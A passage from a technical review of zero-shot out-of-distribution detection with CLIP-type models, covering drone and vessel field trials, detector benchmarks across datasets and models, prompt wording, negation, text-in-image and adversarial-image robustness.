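A benchmark of still images gives full credit for a correct answer no matter how late it comes. In a *closed-loop* test, a late answer can fail because the system's decisions move the vehicle and so change what happens next. This made a large difference in the simulated drone flights, where success ranged from 15% to 100% with the same language model choosing the landing site.

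Physical trials also expose problems absent from images and simple simulations. When Sinha and colleagues' drone diverted to its alternative landing box, air pushed back from the surface lifted it, an effect the planner's model of its motion did not include. The drone still reached the box, although it passed through a blind spot in the motion-capture system tracking its position and made a small jump before landing.

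The reasoning also worked in those flights. The drone had seen other drones on the ground during normal operation, but the monitor raised an alarm when one occupied the landing box. When an unfamiliar keyboard on the ground set off the alarm, the drone slowed down, the language model judged the keyboard harmless, and the drone then landed. In a separate trial of FORTRESS, a drone chose a model building with a roof garden over others with a fire, construction work or parked cars.

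Christensen and colleagues tested their system on the water in five runs, each with a diver's flag on a buoy. They triggered the alarm by hand. GPT-5 with medium reasoning took about 30 seconds to answer. In the run they describe in detail, it recognised the flag and chose a path down the middle of the channel, away from the buoy. In every run, a person on shore then took over with a joystick and docked the vessel safely.

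The operators did not experience the delay because they came to the control station only after the model had chosen a manoeuvre and the vessel had begun it. Christensen and colleagues cite research suggesting that taking control of a highly automated inland vessel can require more than 20 seconds, so an attentive operator might be steering before a 30-second answer arrived. They recommend a model that answers within ten seconds and reassesses the scene repeatedly, with slower models reserved for when there is time. The operators also found the model's explanations too long to read while acting, and some ignored the text.

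Five successes in five runs are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 45%, and this bound applies only to diver's flags in one sheltered harbour. The 500 simulated flights give a much tighter bound, but they varied only the drone's starting position and the moment of the anomaly. The language model received a ready-made text description of the scene, and a flight counted as a success if the drone reached the region the model had named, whether or not that was the right place to land.

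## What happens when the domain or the model changes

Most developers of these detectors tested them with ImageNet as the familiar data and CLIP as the model. Someone who works with satellite images, or with a newer model, has to assume that the detector that did best in those tests will also work best for them. De la Jara and colleagues tested this assumption in July 2026, in the same audit that showed how little NegLabel's dictionary words change from task to task.

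### Seven detectors on seventeen datasets

They ran seven detectors with one CLIP model on seventeen ID datasets, from bird species to satellite tiles and quick line drawings. The seven include MCM, its regional version GL-MCM, and NegLabel. The other four work as follows:

- *Sharp softmax* is MCM at CLIP's own temperature of 0.01.
- *Highest similarity* skips the softmax.
- *Energy* is log Σ exp(s_j) over the similarities s_j. Similarities differ so little that it mostly reflects their average.
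- *Mahalanobis distance* measures how far an image's vector lies from the average vectors of the ID classes, allowing for how much those vectors normally vary. It needs ID images but no labels, because CLIP guesses their classes.

The figures are FPR95, for a selection of the datasets:

| ID images | Sharp softmax | Highest similarity | Energy | MCM | GL-MCM | Mahalanobis | NegLabel |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
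| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 68 | 75 | 97 | 61 | 51 | 96 | 47 |
| CUB-200 (bird species) | 77 | 2 | 21 | 23 | 47 | 2 | 2 |
| EuroSAT (satellite tiles) | 98 | 61 | 22 | 98 | 88 | 0 | 38 |
| Quickdraw (line drawings) | 97 | 40 | 16 | 97 | 96 | 0 | 45 |
| Infographics | 90 | 100 | 100 | 87 | 86 | 81 | 49 |
| CIFAR-100 | 87 | 65 | 78 | 83 | 68 | 39 | 89 |
| MNIST (digits) | 35 | 24 | 33 | 32 | 32 | 0 | 70 |
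| Mean of 16 datasets | 64 | 51 | 68 | 56 | 52 | 35 | 37 |
| Worst of 16 datasets | 98 | 100 | 100 | 98 | 96 | 96 | 89 |

(The mean and worst rows leave out a dataset of textures, because some of its OOD images came from the same source.)

Every detector accepted more than 80% of the OOD images on at least one dataset. NegLabel had the lowest worst-case rate, 89% on CIFAR-100. Mahalanobis distance had the lowest mean rate, but on ImageNet it was no better than accepting images at random.

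Some of these failures may be partly due to the test design. Fourteen of the datasets shared one pool of OOD images, mostly ordinary photographs, and De la Jara and colleagues did not remove photographs of things on each dataset's ID list. If the ID images are drawings and "dog" is on the list, a photograph of a dog in the pool counts as OOD. A detector that accepts the photograph has matched it to the right word but is marked wrong. The shared pool also makes some tests very easy for a detector that looks only at images. Mahalanobis distance probably scored 0% on satellite tiles because photographs look nothing like them, so the score doesn't show that it could detect an unfamiliar kind of land use.

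Five of the tests avoid this problem because their OOD images were chosen to suit their ID classes. These are the two ImageNet lists, the two CIFAR collections and MNIST. Five of the seven detectors still exceed 80% on at least one of them. The other two are GL-MCM, whose worst result is 68%, and highest similarity, whose worst is 75%. So there is still reason not to rely on one benchmark, but NegLabel is no longer the safest choice.

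### Changing only the model

De la Jara and colleagues then compared CLIP with SigLIP2 and PE-Core, two models from 2025 that also match images with text. They used the five detectors that need neither a dictionary nor fitting to in-distribution images, and grouped the datasets into 13 settings. In 7 of the 13 settings, the best detector depended on the model.

The effect of keeping the same detector after changing models varies widely. On Caltech-101, a collection of everyday objects, sharp softmax was the best detector for CLIP. A user who kept it after switching to PE-Core would accept 32.5% of OOD images, compared with 12.4% using highest similarity. In the setting that combines drawings, paintings and other styles, keeping CLIP's best detector would worsen results by at most 0.6 points.

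The averages are also more stable than the count of winners suggests. Highest similarity had the lowest mean FPR95 of the five with every model:

| Detector | CLIP | SigLIP2 | PE-Core |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Highest similarity | 41.3 | 31.1 | 27.1 |
| GL-MCM | 44.8 | 48.5 | 37.6 |
| MCM | 48.2 | 47.4 | 36.1 |
| Sharp softmax | 57.2 | 59.8 | 48.1 |
| Energy | 63.3 | 56.4 | 58.8 |

On the full ImageNet list, though, MCM beat highest similarity with all three models. A developer who tested only on ImageNet would have discarded the simpler score, which did better on average elsewhere.

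### Level and sharpness

De la Jara and colleagues explain these reversals with two properties of an image's similarities to the class names. *Level* is the highest similarity, and *sharpness* is its lead over the average of all the similarities. Three invented images show how they differ:

| Image | Similarities | Level | Sharpness | MCM score at τ = 1 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 0.30, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.067 | 0.356 |
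| B | 0.25, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.067 | 0.356 |
| C | 0.30, 0.28, 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.013 | 0.338 |

Image B fits every name 0.05 less well than image A. In the softmax, that multiplies every term by the same factor, which cancels out:

e^0.30 / (e^0.30 + 2e^0.20) = e^0.25 / (e^0.25 + 2e^0.15) = 0.356

No MCM threshold can separate A from B, though a threshold of 0.27 on the highest similarity does. Highest similarity in turn can't separate A from C, but MCM can. With K classes and similarities that differ little compared with the temperature τ, MCM is approximately

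S_MCM ≈ 1/K + sharpness / (Kτ)

so it contains almost no information except sharpness.

On the bird dataset, MCM accepted 23% of the OOD images, while highest similarity accepted 2%. A photograph of a sparrow probably fits many of the 200 bird names fairly well, so its best match is only slightly above the average. A photograph of a teapot fits all of them badly, so highest similarity separates the two easily. ImageNet's names cover so many things that an OOD photograph often matches one fairly well, but a familiar photograph is more likely to match one name clearly better than the rest. When De la Jara and colleagues drew random subsets of ImageNet's classes, highest similarity fell further behind MCM as the number of names grew.

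This explanation is hard to use in advance, because we class a dataset as one where level matters largely when detectors that use level do well on it, and we need OOD images to test that. It also doesn't explain every failure. With paintings or infographics as ID, every detector without outside words accepted at least 81% of the OOD images.

### Taking the lowest of three percentiles

Since users can't know which property will matter, De la Jara and colleagues propose checking both. Their Complementary Evidence Guard (CEG) is an addition to an existing detector:

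1. A program computes the detector's own score, the level and the sharpness for 1,000 unlabelled ID images. Its versions of level and sharpness also include measurements from separate regions of the image.
2. For a new image, it converts each of the three numbers into a percentile, the share of those ID images that score no higher.
3. It keeps the lowest percentile and accepts the image if this exceeds a threshold, which a further 1,000 ID images determine.

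An image at the 60th percentile for MCM and for sharpness but at the 1st for level gets a score of 0.01. Accepting 95% of ID images requires a threshold between about 0.017 and 0.05, depending on how closely the three percentiles agree. The guard therefore rejects this image, even though only its level is unusual.

With the guard, MCM's average FPR95 fell from 42.6% to 30.5% over the five tests with suitable OOD images, weighted so that ImageNet, CIFAR and MNIST count equally. The drop was large on CIFAR-100 (82.4% to 56.8%) and small on the full ImageNet list (60.0% to 53.9%). The five detectors that use only class names also performed much more alike. Their FPR95 ranged from 38.1% to 68.0% without the guard and from 28.8% to 32.1% with it.

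Extra caution alone does not explain the gain. When De la Jara and colleagues replaced level and sharpness with random noise, FPR95 rose to 54.1%. Adding only level to MCM lowered FPR95 to 32.0%, and adding only sharpness lowered it to 37.5%. As expected, level had the larger effect, because MCM already measures sharpness.

However, the developers had designed the guard on smaller samples from the same five tests. Trials with the other two models are a fairer check because all the settings were fixed beforehand. The guard lowered MCM's average FPR95 by 14.3 points with SigLIP2 and 8.6 with PE-Core, but raised FPR95 on 5 of the 10 individual tests, including both ImageNet lists with SigLIP2. In a wider comparison of three detectors on nine versions of the three models, it made 55 of 135 results worse, one of them by 16 points. A milder form, which gives the original detector two thirds of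 the weight, made only 14 worse, none by more than about one point, but its average gain was 1.5 points instead of 5.7. De la Jara and colleagues chose that weight after seeing where the full guard had failed.

The guard fails when one of its measurements is unreliable and overrides a good detector. Energy worked well on satellite tiles, but adding the guard raised its FPR95 from 16.8% to 24.1%. The guard also accepts an unfamiliar image if it looks normal by all three measures.

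Switching from MCM to highest similarity may be simpler than adding a guard to MCM. Averaged over the nine model versions, MCM's FPR95 was 48.1% alone and 38.0% with the guard, while highest similarity's was 33.7% alone and 31.5% with the guard. The advantage of switching came from the newer models. For the three versions of CLIP, guarded MCM did better (32.9% against 38.8%).

De la Jara and colleagues call their experiments "fully zero-shot", but Miyai and colleagues reserve that term for methods that use no ID images in training or inference. The guard does not meet that definition because it needs a couple of thousand unlabelled normal images. This is a modest requirement for most users, but such images may be impossible to obtain for a robot entering surroundings that nobody has photographed.

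### Familiar objects among the unfamiliar images

In their survey of CLIP-like detectors, Li and colleagues describe the four usual OOD collections for ImageNet as rigorously filtered to avoid any overlap with the ID classes. But De la Jara and colleagues found the same photograph of an igloo in both Places and ImageNet, so the filtering was not perfect.

De la Jara and colleagues also checked how similar the OOD images are to ImageNet's. For each image, they used CLIP to find the most similar of 25,000 ImageNet photographs. A threshold that accepted 95% of other ImageNet photographs also accepted between 93.7% and 99.3% of the images in each of the four OOD collections. They caution that these rates do not measure how many images are duplicates. With the same CLIP model, MCM, which compares images with class names, accepted only 42.7% of the OOD images on this test. The distance to the nearest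 photograph is therefore a poor detector here, and comparing images with class names picks up differences that it misses.

Contamination can make a detector look worse than it is, because the test counts it as an error when the detector correctly accepts a familiar object. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, found that many detectors work better than earlier tests suggested once contaminated images are removed. They assembled NINCO as a cleaner collection. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) reports that NINCO has 5,879 images in 64 classes and that its creators inspected each image to make sure it contained no ID object.

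But NINCO is also one of the harder collections on which MCM did badly in Kim and Hwang's tests. In the audit, MCM again accepted about 80% of NINCO's images as in-distribution with CLIP, and still accepted 65.8% with SigLIP2 and 71.0% with PE-Core, errors that contamination can't explain.

### Classes that CLIP has already seen

Cleaning the test images does not change what the model learned beforehand. CLIP's training data probably includes many pictures of the plants and animals that serve as unknown classes in these tests. As Li and colleagues point out, a class in this field is usually called "unknown" if the detector has had no images of it, even if the method supplies its name. CLIP meets even that definition only if its pretraining images are not counted. A critic can object that the tests measure how well CLIP recognises things it has seen before that are missing from the list of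 known classes.

Ming and colleagues define OOD by the task's classes, so an input can be OOD even if CLIP was trained on similar images. A wildlife camera with a list of 20 mammals, for example, should reject a bicycle. It makes no difference to the user if the detector succeeds because CLIP was trained on images of bicycles. The detector may legitimately use what CLIP learned from them, since that information will still be available when the camera is in the forest.

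Both sides are partly right. If a user's unexpected inputs will be common things photographed in the usual way, the results are evidence that what CLIP learned in training will help. But the results don't show how the detector will handle a vehicle designed after CLIP was trained, or a defect that occurs in only one factory. Even for common things, the results could be too optimistic if CLIP was trained on some of the test photographs, many of which come from public websites. A test with objects and photographs newer than the model would show how much this matters, but the audit doesn't include one.

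### Wildlife cameras and satellites

When in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) images come from different collections, a detector can tell them apart by style. Noda, Miyai and colleagues (2025) reduce this problem in *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection…* by dividing single collections into ID and OOD classes. Their ImageNet-X test splits ImageNet's 1,000 classes in half and separates closely related ones, so that the dalmatian is ID and the Great Pyrenees, another dog, is OOD.

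They did the same with two collections from practical applications. The first contains photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, with 91 species as ID and the remaining 90 species and images without animals as OOD. The second contains satellite images of 62 kinds of building and land use, 31 of them ID. Both tests include images from new camera locations or different years, which the detector should still accept if they show an ID class.

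Noda and colleagues compared nine methods, five of which appear below. NegPrompt learns a set of negative prompts from 16 ID images per class. The "usual" and "similar" columns use all of ImageNet's classes as ID, with OOD images from other collections. The figures are AUROC:

| Method | Usual OOD images | Similar OOD classes | ImageNet-X | Wildlife cameras | Satellite images |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
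| MCM | 90.5 | 63.7 | 74.3 | 76.4 | 52.8 |
| NegLabel | 94.8 | 70.4 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 53.7 |
| CLIPN | 93.8 | 82.5 | 77.1 | 61.6 | 55.9 |
| CoOp | 92.4 | 67.5 | 76.6 | 71.4 | 56.4 |
| NegPrompt | 92.7 | 76.9 | 81.0 | 57.6 | 56.3 |

NegPrompt was the best of the nine methods on ImageNet-X and the worst on the wildlife cameras. On satellite images, every method scored between 51% and 56%, close to chance. The perfect result for Mahalanobis distance on satellite tiles came on an easier task, which was to tell the tiles from ordinary photographs. Telling a familiar kind of building from an unfamiliar one is much harder when both appear from above.

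CLIP's class names describe these images poorly. Using the names alone, CLIP correctly identified only 8% of the ID wildlife images from the original camera locations and 15% from new ones. MCM's AUROC of 76% is surprisingly good given that accuracy. Perhaps the images without animals helped, since a detector could reject those without identifying any species.

Training on a few labelled images raised accuracy without improving detection. CoOp identified 41% of the wildlife images correctly, but its AUROC was five points lower than MCM's. A user who compared the two by their accuracy on the familiar animals would have chosen the worse detector here.

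Changes in appearance affected the methods more uniformly than changes in the classes or the domain. When Noda and colleagues added artistic renditions, corrupted images and a newer set of photographs to ImageNet-X, AUROC fell by 4 to 7 points for every method, but the ranking of the methods stayed almost the same (a rank correlation of 0.90).

### Which layer to use for medical images

All these detectors use the vector from the last layer of CLIP's image network, but earlier layers may keep details that the last one discards, such as texture. In *Layer Selection in VLMs for Zero-Shot OOD Detection via Multi-Resolution Entropy Estimation* (September 2026), Rai, Di Salvo and colleagues calculated an MCM score from each layer of UniMedCLIP and BioMedCLIP, two medical versions of CLIP. With UniMedCLIP, early layers worked best for microscope images of tumour tissue and middle layers for brain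 scans.

A user without OOD images still has to choose which layers to use. Rai and colleagues adapt a rule from *Mysteries of the Deep* (De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2025). For each combination of up to four layers that includes the last, they average the layers' scores and make a histogram of the averages for the ID images. They pick the combination whose histogram has the lowest entropy, meaning that the ID scores are concentrated in a few bars. They hope that the scores of OOD images will fall outside those bars.

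The result depends on how many bars the histogram has. On one brain test, changing only this number shifted AUROC by up to 19.3 points, so Rai and colleagues average the entropy over five histograms with 4 to 64 bars. The figures below are AUROC. "Near" OOD images show tissue from other tumours, species or laboratories, or are CT scans instead of MRI. "Far" OOD images come from medical collections that differ more.

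| Test | Model | Last layer only | One histogram | Five histograms |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tissue, near | UniMedCLIP | 50.5 | 29.1 | 54.6 |
| Tissue, near | BioMedCLIP | 52.7 | 32.1 | 36.4 |
| Tissue, far | UniMedCLIP | 84.3 | 97.1 | 97.4 |
| Tissue, far | BioMedCLIP | 46.3 | 99.8 | 99.5 |
| Brain, near | UniMedCLIP | 55.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Brain, near | BioMedCLIP | 90.4 | 50.0 | 97.3 |
| Brain, far | UniMedCLIP | 8.6 | 97.7 | 99.2 |
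| Brain, far | BioMedCLIP | 49.0 | 60.7 | 100.0 |

The new rule did very well on the brain scans and on distant tissue images. On similar tissue, which is harder and probably more realistic, it was barely better than chance with one model and much worse than chance with the other.

A different brain test undermined the rule further. In *CLASP*, Islam, Panambur and colleagues (2026) used MRI scans of healthy brains as ID and scans with glioma, a type of brain tumour, as OOD. The five-histogram method had an AUROC of 15.2% with UniMedCLIP and 14.1% with BioMedCLIP, so it usually rated the tumour scans as *more* normal than the healthy ones. Islam and colleagues also compared many combinations of layers on the tissue images and found only a weak link between low entropy and good detection. Concentrated ID scores don't help if the OOD scores fall in the same place or on the wrong side.

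An AUROC of 15% means the scores contain information, because reversing them would give 85%. But nobody could know to reverse them without seeing OOD images. CLASP avoids this problem by measuring distance from normal in any direction. It takes the similarity between each selected layer and each text prompt, adds a compressed image vector, and fits a bell-shaped distribution to these numbers for the ID images. An unusually high score therefore also counts as abnormal. On the tumour test, CLASP's AUROC was at least 99.97% with both models.

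That figure probably overstates how well CLASP detects tumours. The healthy and tumour scans come from different projects, so CLASP may be responding partly to how each project recorded and processed them. Its results on chest X-rays suggest the same problem. It detected children's X-rays almost perfectly when the ID images came from another collection, but with UniMedCLIP it reached an AUROC of only 65% to 66% on X-rays of diseases missing from the ID list. The X-rays of those diseases came from a collection so closely related to the ID one that the test's designers had to remove duplicates.

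### A theory of changing environments

Instead of choosing a detector by trial, one could try to predict when detection will fail. Sekeh and Wisell (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Environment-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection for Vision-Language Models*, attempted this in October 2026 for a model that moves through a series of environments, each with its own class names. In their main analysis, an image's score is its highest similarity to the current names. The *score gap* g is the average score of images from the current environment minus the average score of images from another one. If g is positive and v is the sum of the two groups' variances, then

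AUROC ≥ g² / (g² + v)

The formula follows from Cantelli's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can fall far below its average. If the gap is 0.05 and both groups have a standard deviation of 0.02, then v is 0.0008 and AUROC is at least 76%. If the scores were normally distributed, AUROC would be about 96%, well above this lower bound.

Sekeh and Wisell call an environment "hard" if the gap is no larger than a chosen margin, and they conclude that no threshold can reliably reject its images while keeping the ID images. The mathematics supports a weaker conclusion, because the definition ignores the variance. With a margin of 0.05, a gap of 0.01 and standard deviations of 0.001, an environment counts as hard, yet the formula above guarantees an AUROC of at least 98%. Their theorem for hard environments gives a minimum share of OOD images that will be accepted, but this minimum can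 be tiny. With the same margin, if ID images score 0.30 on average and the threshold is 0.24, the theorem guarantees only that at least 1.3% of the OOD images will be accepted.

Their result about old class names is more useful. Suppose a robot moves from a warehouse to a street and keeps "forklift" on its list of class names. Adding names to a list never lowers an image's highest similarity to the names on it, so at a fixed threshold, keeping old names can make the robot accept more warehouse images but never fewer. This is an error only if the robot is supposed to treat forklifts as abnormal on the street. The extra names can also raise the scores of street images, so resetting the threshold to accept 95% of those may cancel some or all of the effect.

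Sekeh and Wisell propose weighting the old names instead of pooling them with the new ones. Their score adds a second MCM term for the previous environment's names if the two environments are similar, and subtracts it if they are not. They prove that this accepts no more OOD images than MCM, but only when the environments are similar and the two scores use different thresholds. The proof also assumes limits on how well OOD images can match the old and new names. Sekeh and Wisell ran no experiments, so they did not check these limits on real data, and it remains unknown whether the weighted score detects more OOD images than MCM when both accept the same share of familiar ones.

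## What happens when the wording changes

Two people who describe the same normal scene in different words can get different alarms, even with the same camera, model and surroundings. In *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection*, Lee, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested how much the wording matters compared with image noise.

Their detector resembles MCM, but its softmax also includes OOD prompts, phrases such as "an unrelated object" that should fit unfamiliar images better than familiar ones:

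S(x) = exp(s_best / τ) / [Σ_i exp(s_i / τ) + Σ_j exp(n_j / τ)]

Here s_i are the similarities to the K known classes, s_best is the highest of them, and n_j are the similarities to the OOD prompts. Lee and colleagues used as many OOD prompts as known classes.

### How much of the advantage comes from language

They first compared this detector with image-only ones, using ImageNet as the familiar data. The best image-only detector on average was MaxLogit, which takes the largest logit of an ordinary classifier. The figures are FPR95:

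| OOD images | MaxLogit, ResNet-50 | CLIP ResNet-50 | CLIP ViT-B/16 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| iNaturalist | 44.3 | 24.1 | 23.8 |
| SUN | 54.2 | 37.5 | 30.5 |
| Places | 63.0 | 44.5 | 29.8 |
| Textures | 48.9 | 39.2 | 47.4 |
| Average | 52.60 | 36.33 | 32.87 |

CLIP ViT-B/16 had an average AUROC of 92.62%, compared with 87.81% for MaxLogit, an image-only detector. Lee and colleagues call CLIP's lead consistent, but ODIN, another image-only detector, wrongly accepted 47.0% of the textures, slightly fewer than CLIP ViT-B/16 did.

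They attribute the lead to language. But CLIP also learned from 400 million captioned images, while the image-only classifiers learned from 1.28 million ImageNet photographs. A fairer comparison would use the same image features with and without words. Ming and colleagues trained a linear classifier on CLIP's image features and scored it by energy. The prompts improve on that classifier by only about 3 points in FPR95 and 0.3 in AUROC on the same four collections. Their clearer advantage is that they need no labelled photographs.

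Training data also affects detection when the architecture and prompts stay the same. A ViT-B/16 trained on LAION, a public collection of captioned images, accepted fewer iNaturalist images than OpenAI's version (18.3% against 23.8%) but more textures (55.4% against 47.4%). *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) reports that the source of CLIP's training data affects OOD detection more than the quantity does.

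### Rephrasing the known classes

To test the effect of wording, Lee and colleagues kept the OOD prompts fixed and rewrote the prompts for the known classes, using synonyms, paraphrases and different sentence structures. They measured how far each rewritten set moved from the original in CLIP's text space and how much AUROC changed. Sets that moved farther tended to have lower AUROC, with a correlation of about −0.42.

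That is a moderate correlation. Its square is 0.18, so distance accounts for about 18% of the variation in the results and is a poor guide to whether a particular rewording is safe. The correlation also doesn't measure how much a typical rewording worsens the results. NegLabel is a better indication of how large the effect can be, since changing only its template raised FPR95 by more than 11 points.

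### Why "pet" is a bad word for the unknown

In another test, the known classes were breeds of pet, and Lee and colleagues added "a photo of a pet" to the OOD prompts. They did the same with food, birds and dogs. Detection became considerably worse in all four cases.

The denominator of the score explains why. Take two known breeds, beagle and pug, a temperature of 0.01 and these invented similarities:

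| Image | Best breed | Other breed | "an unrelated object" | "a pet" | Score without "a pet" | Score with "a pet" |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Beagle (ID) | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.997 | 0.730 |
| Bicycle (OOD) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.245 | 0.237 |

"A pet" describes the beagle correctly, so it adds a large term to the beagle's denominator and almost nothing to the bicycle's. Familiar images lose most of their score advantage over unfamiliar ones, so a threshold that still accepts 95% of familiar images also accepts more unfamiliar ones.

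This explains the direction of the effect but perhaps not its size. Lee and colleagues used a temperature of 1 in their main experiments. With 37 breeds and 37 OOD prompts at that temperature, one extra prompt would lower the beagle's score by about 1.4% and the bicycle's by 1.3%, which would hardly affect detection. A large drop would require a lower temperature or many such broad prompts.

The opposite mistake is using a word that is too narrow. *NegRefine* (2025) describes negative labels that are subcategories of a known class, such as "beagle" when the class is "dog". CLIP tends to give specific labels higher similarities than general ones, so the negative label can score higher than the correct class name.

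An image of a known class can be wrongly rejected even if no single outside word matches it better than the right name. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) distinguishes errors caused by one dominant negative text from errors caused by the sum of many. Suppose the right name has a similarity of 0.28 and 100 outside words have 0.24 each. At a temperature of 0.01, each outside word contributes 1.8% as much as the name, but together they reduce the name's share of the total to 0.35.

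### Noise in the image and changes in the text

Image noise had much less effect on Lee and colleagues' detector. AUROC stayed nearly level under Gaussian noise and most kinds of blur. Salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, lowered it more at high intensity.

The familiar and unfamiliar images were both blurred in this test, so it shows that the detector can still separate known from unknown objects in blurred images. It doesn't show that the detector would detect the blur itself, as a monitor meant to catch fog or a dirty lens should. Individual verdicts can also change while AUROC stays level, and motion blur changed many of the hazard verdicts in Richards' driving test.

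Lee and colleagues conclude that these detectors are robust to image noise but "highly fragile" to changes in the text. Their evidence for the fragility is weaker. Besides the rephrasing test, they varied the length and vocabulary of the OOD prompts. Moderately complex prompts worked best for iNaturalist, while longer ones could make detection worse on textures. But lengthening a prompt usually changes its meaning too, and they did not test typing errors or deliberate attacks.

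In *Robustness in Both Domains*, Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned CLIP's text encoder to resist attacks on its text input, which significantly improved classification under attack. It is unclear how much such attacks matter for OOD detection, because the operator normally stores the prompts and an outsider would need access to change them. Detectors that generate words for each image are more exposed, because anyone who can influence the image may also influence the words.

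### Rules that contain "no"

Written operating conditions are often exclusions, such as "no pedestrians" or "no heavy rain". *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) tested whether CLIP-type models can use such phrases. In one task, the model had to choose the correct description of an image from four options. On everyday photographs, CLIP was right 82% of the time when the correct answer stated what the image contained, and 3% when it stated what was missing.

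CLIP scored below the 25% expected from guessing, so its errors were systematic. Suppose a photograph shows a dog and no cat. The correct answer might be "This image does not include a cat", and a wrong one "This image does not include a dog". A model that ignores "not" scores the wrong answer higher because that answer names something in the photograph. Alhamoud and colleagues found that CLIP gives "a dog" and "no dog" almost the same vector.

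This could reverse a driving monitor's decisions. In an invented example, a crowded street has a similarity of 0.29 to "a street with no pedestrians", and an empty street has a similarity of 0.24. A monitor that accepts scores above 0.27 would accept the crowded street and flag the empty one. Using "no fog" to check the landing system's written conditions would have the same problem.

The simplest remedy is to keep the negation out of the prompt. The monitor can compare the image with "a street with pedestrians" and "an empty street", and raise an alarm if the first fits better. A distant pedestrian may still be too small to affect the similarity score.

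Larger models did no better in Alhamoud and colleagues' tests, and neither did the newer SigLIP and AIMV2. One cause may be that few training captions contain a negation. *Not Just What's There* (2026) cites an estimate of at most 0.7%. When Alhamoud and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on millions of captions with negations, its accuracy on another set of four-option questions rose from 39.2% to 54.4%.

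Fixes for negation can also create new errors. ConCLIP, an earlier model trained on negation, separates "a dog" from "no dog" but gives "no dog" and "no car" nearly the same vector. *Omni-NegCLIP* (2026) distinguishes captions that wrongly deny something in the image from captions that correctly say something is absent, and reports that models trained on one kind can do worse than ordinary CLIP on the other. *CLIPN for Zero-Shot OOD Detection* (2023) trains a separate encoder for "no". *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) instead uses a direction in CLIP's existing space that corresponds to negation to adjust the vectors without further training.

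Generative models have trouble with negation too. *NegVQA* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 of them on 7,379 two-choice questions containing negations and found substantially lower accuracy than on the original questions. As model size increased, performance first fell and then rose, so the largest current models may do considerably better.

### Words inside the picture

The image can contain words as well, and CLIP reads them. Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025), in *SCAM*, photographed everyday objects next to a handwritten note with an unrelated word. They then covered the writing to get a clean version of each of the 1,162 images. Each model had to choose between the object's name and the written word. The figures are accuracy:

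| Model | Writing covered | Writing visible |
|---|---:|---:|
| CLIP ViT-L/14, OpenAI's training data | 99.1 | 40.1 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, CommonPool training data | 99.5 | 74.7 |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 99.2 | 81.4 |
| LLaVA-1.6-13B | 98.9 | 58.0 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 99.0 | 84.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) | 99.3 | 91.1 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 99.5 | 96.8 |

The 99 CLIP-type models lost an average of 26 points. The two LLaVA models use the same image encoder, so the larger language model apparently makes up for much of the encoder's weakness.

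This test measures classification and doesn't give a false acceptance rate for OOD detection. But detectors such as MCM use the same similarities, so they are open to the same risk. An unknown object next to the name of a known class may pass as normal, and a known object next to a word that names something outside the known classes may be flagged as OOD. This can happen by accident, since streets are full of shop signs, advertisements and lettering on lorries.

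One defence, *Dyslexify* (2025), locates the attention heads (small components of the image encoder) that pass on information about written text, and switches them off. This improved accuracy by up to 22.06% on images with misleading text and reduced it by less than 1% on ordinary ones. The modified model is worse at reading text, which could be a problem for a monitor that has to recognise road signs. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) continues this work with test images that include neon signs and billboards as well as handwritten notes.

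### Images altered to deceive the detector

The resilience to random noise does not extend to changes chosen to mislead the model. Fort (2022), in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, tested this directly on the CLIP detector that knows the names of both the familiar and the unfamiliar classes. He altered 128 unfamiliar images by at most 1/255 of the brightness range at any pixel, far too little for a person to notice. The familiar images were from CIFAR-100 and the unfamiliar ones from CIFAR-10, and the figures are AUROC:

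| Detector | Original images | Altered images |
|---|---:|---:|
| CLIP with known and unknown names | 94.68 | below 10 |
| Image classifier, softmax confidence | 94.28 | 27.48 |
| Image classifier, Mahalanobis distance | 97.98 | 41.33 |
| Image classifier, relative Mahalanobis distance | 97.11 | 71.84 |

The CLIP detector rated altered unknown images as more normal than familiar ones more than nine times out of ten. The image-only detectors also failed, but less badly. One of them subtracts an image's distance to the familiar data as a whole from its distance to each class. Averaging the scores of two detectors of this kind raised AUROC on altered images from about 69% to 78.6%, but Fort did not test averaging with CLIP.

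A separate detector can look for signs of tampering. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) compares each image with a fixed set of general prompts, condenses the similarities and related measurements into 43 numbers, and trains a small network on them to recognise altered images. An ordinary CLIP classifier's confidence was an inconsistent sign of tampering, with an AUROC that ranged from 58% to almost 100%. The new detector scored at least 91% on the kind of attack it had trained on. When the attacks were designed to evade the detector as well, its average fell to 79.3% on one dataset and 83.8% on another, still better than four detectors based on image vectors.

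Other defences try to make CLIP itself harder to mislead. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) describes a method that needs no training and improved classification of altered images on 16 datasets, with little effect on clean ones. Another approach is to train CLIP to resist attacks, but *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) reports that versions trained this way did worse than ordinary CLIP in most tests with natural variation, which is what a monitor will mostly encounter if nobody is attacking it.

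### Averaged prompts and learned prompts

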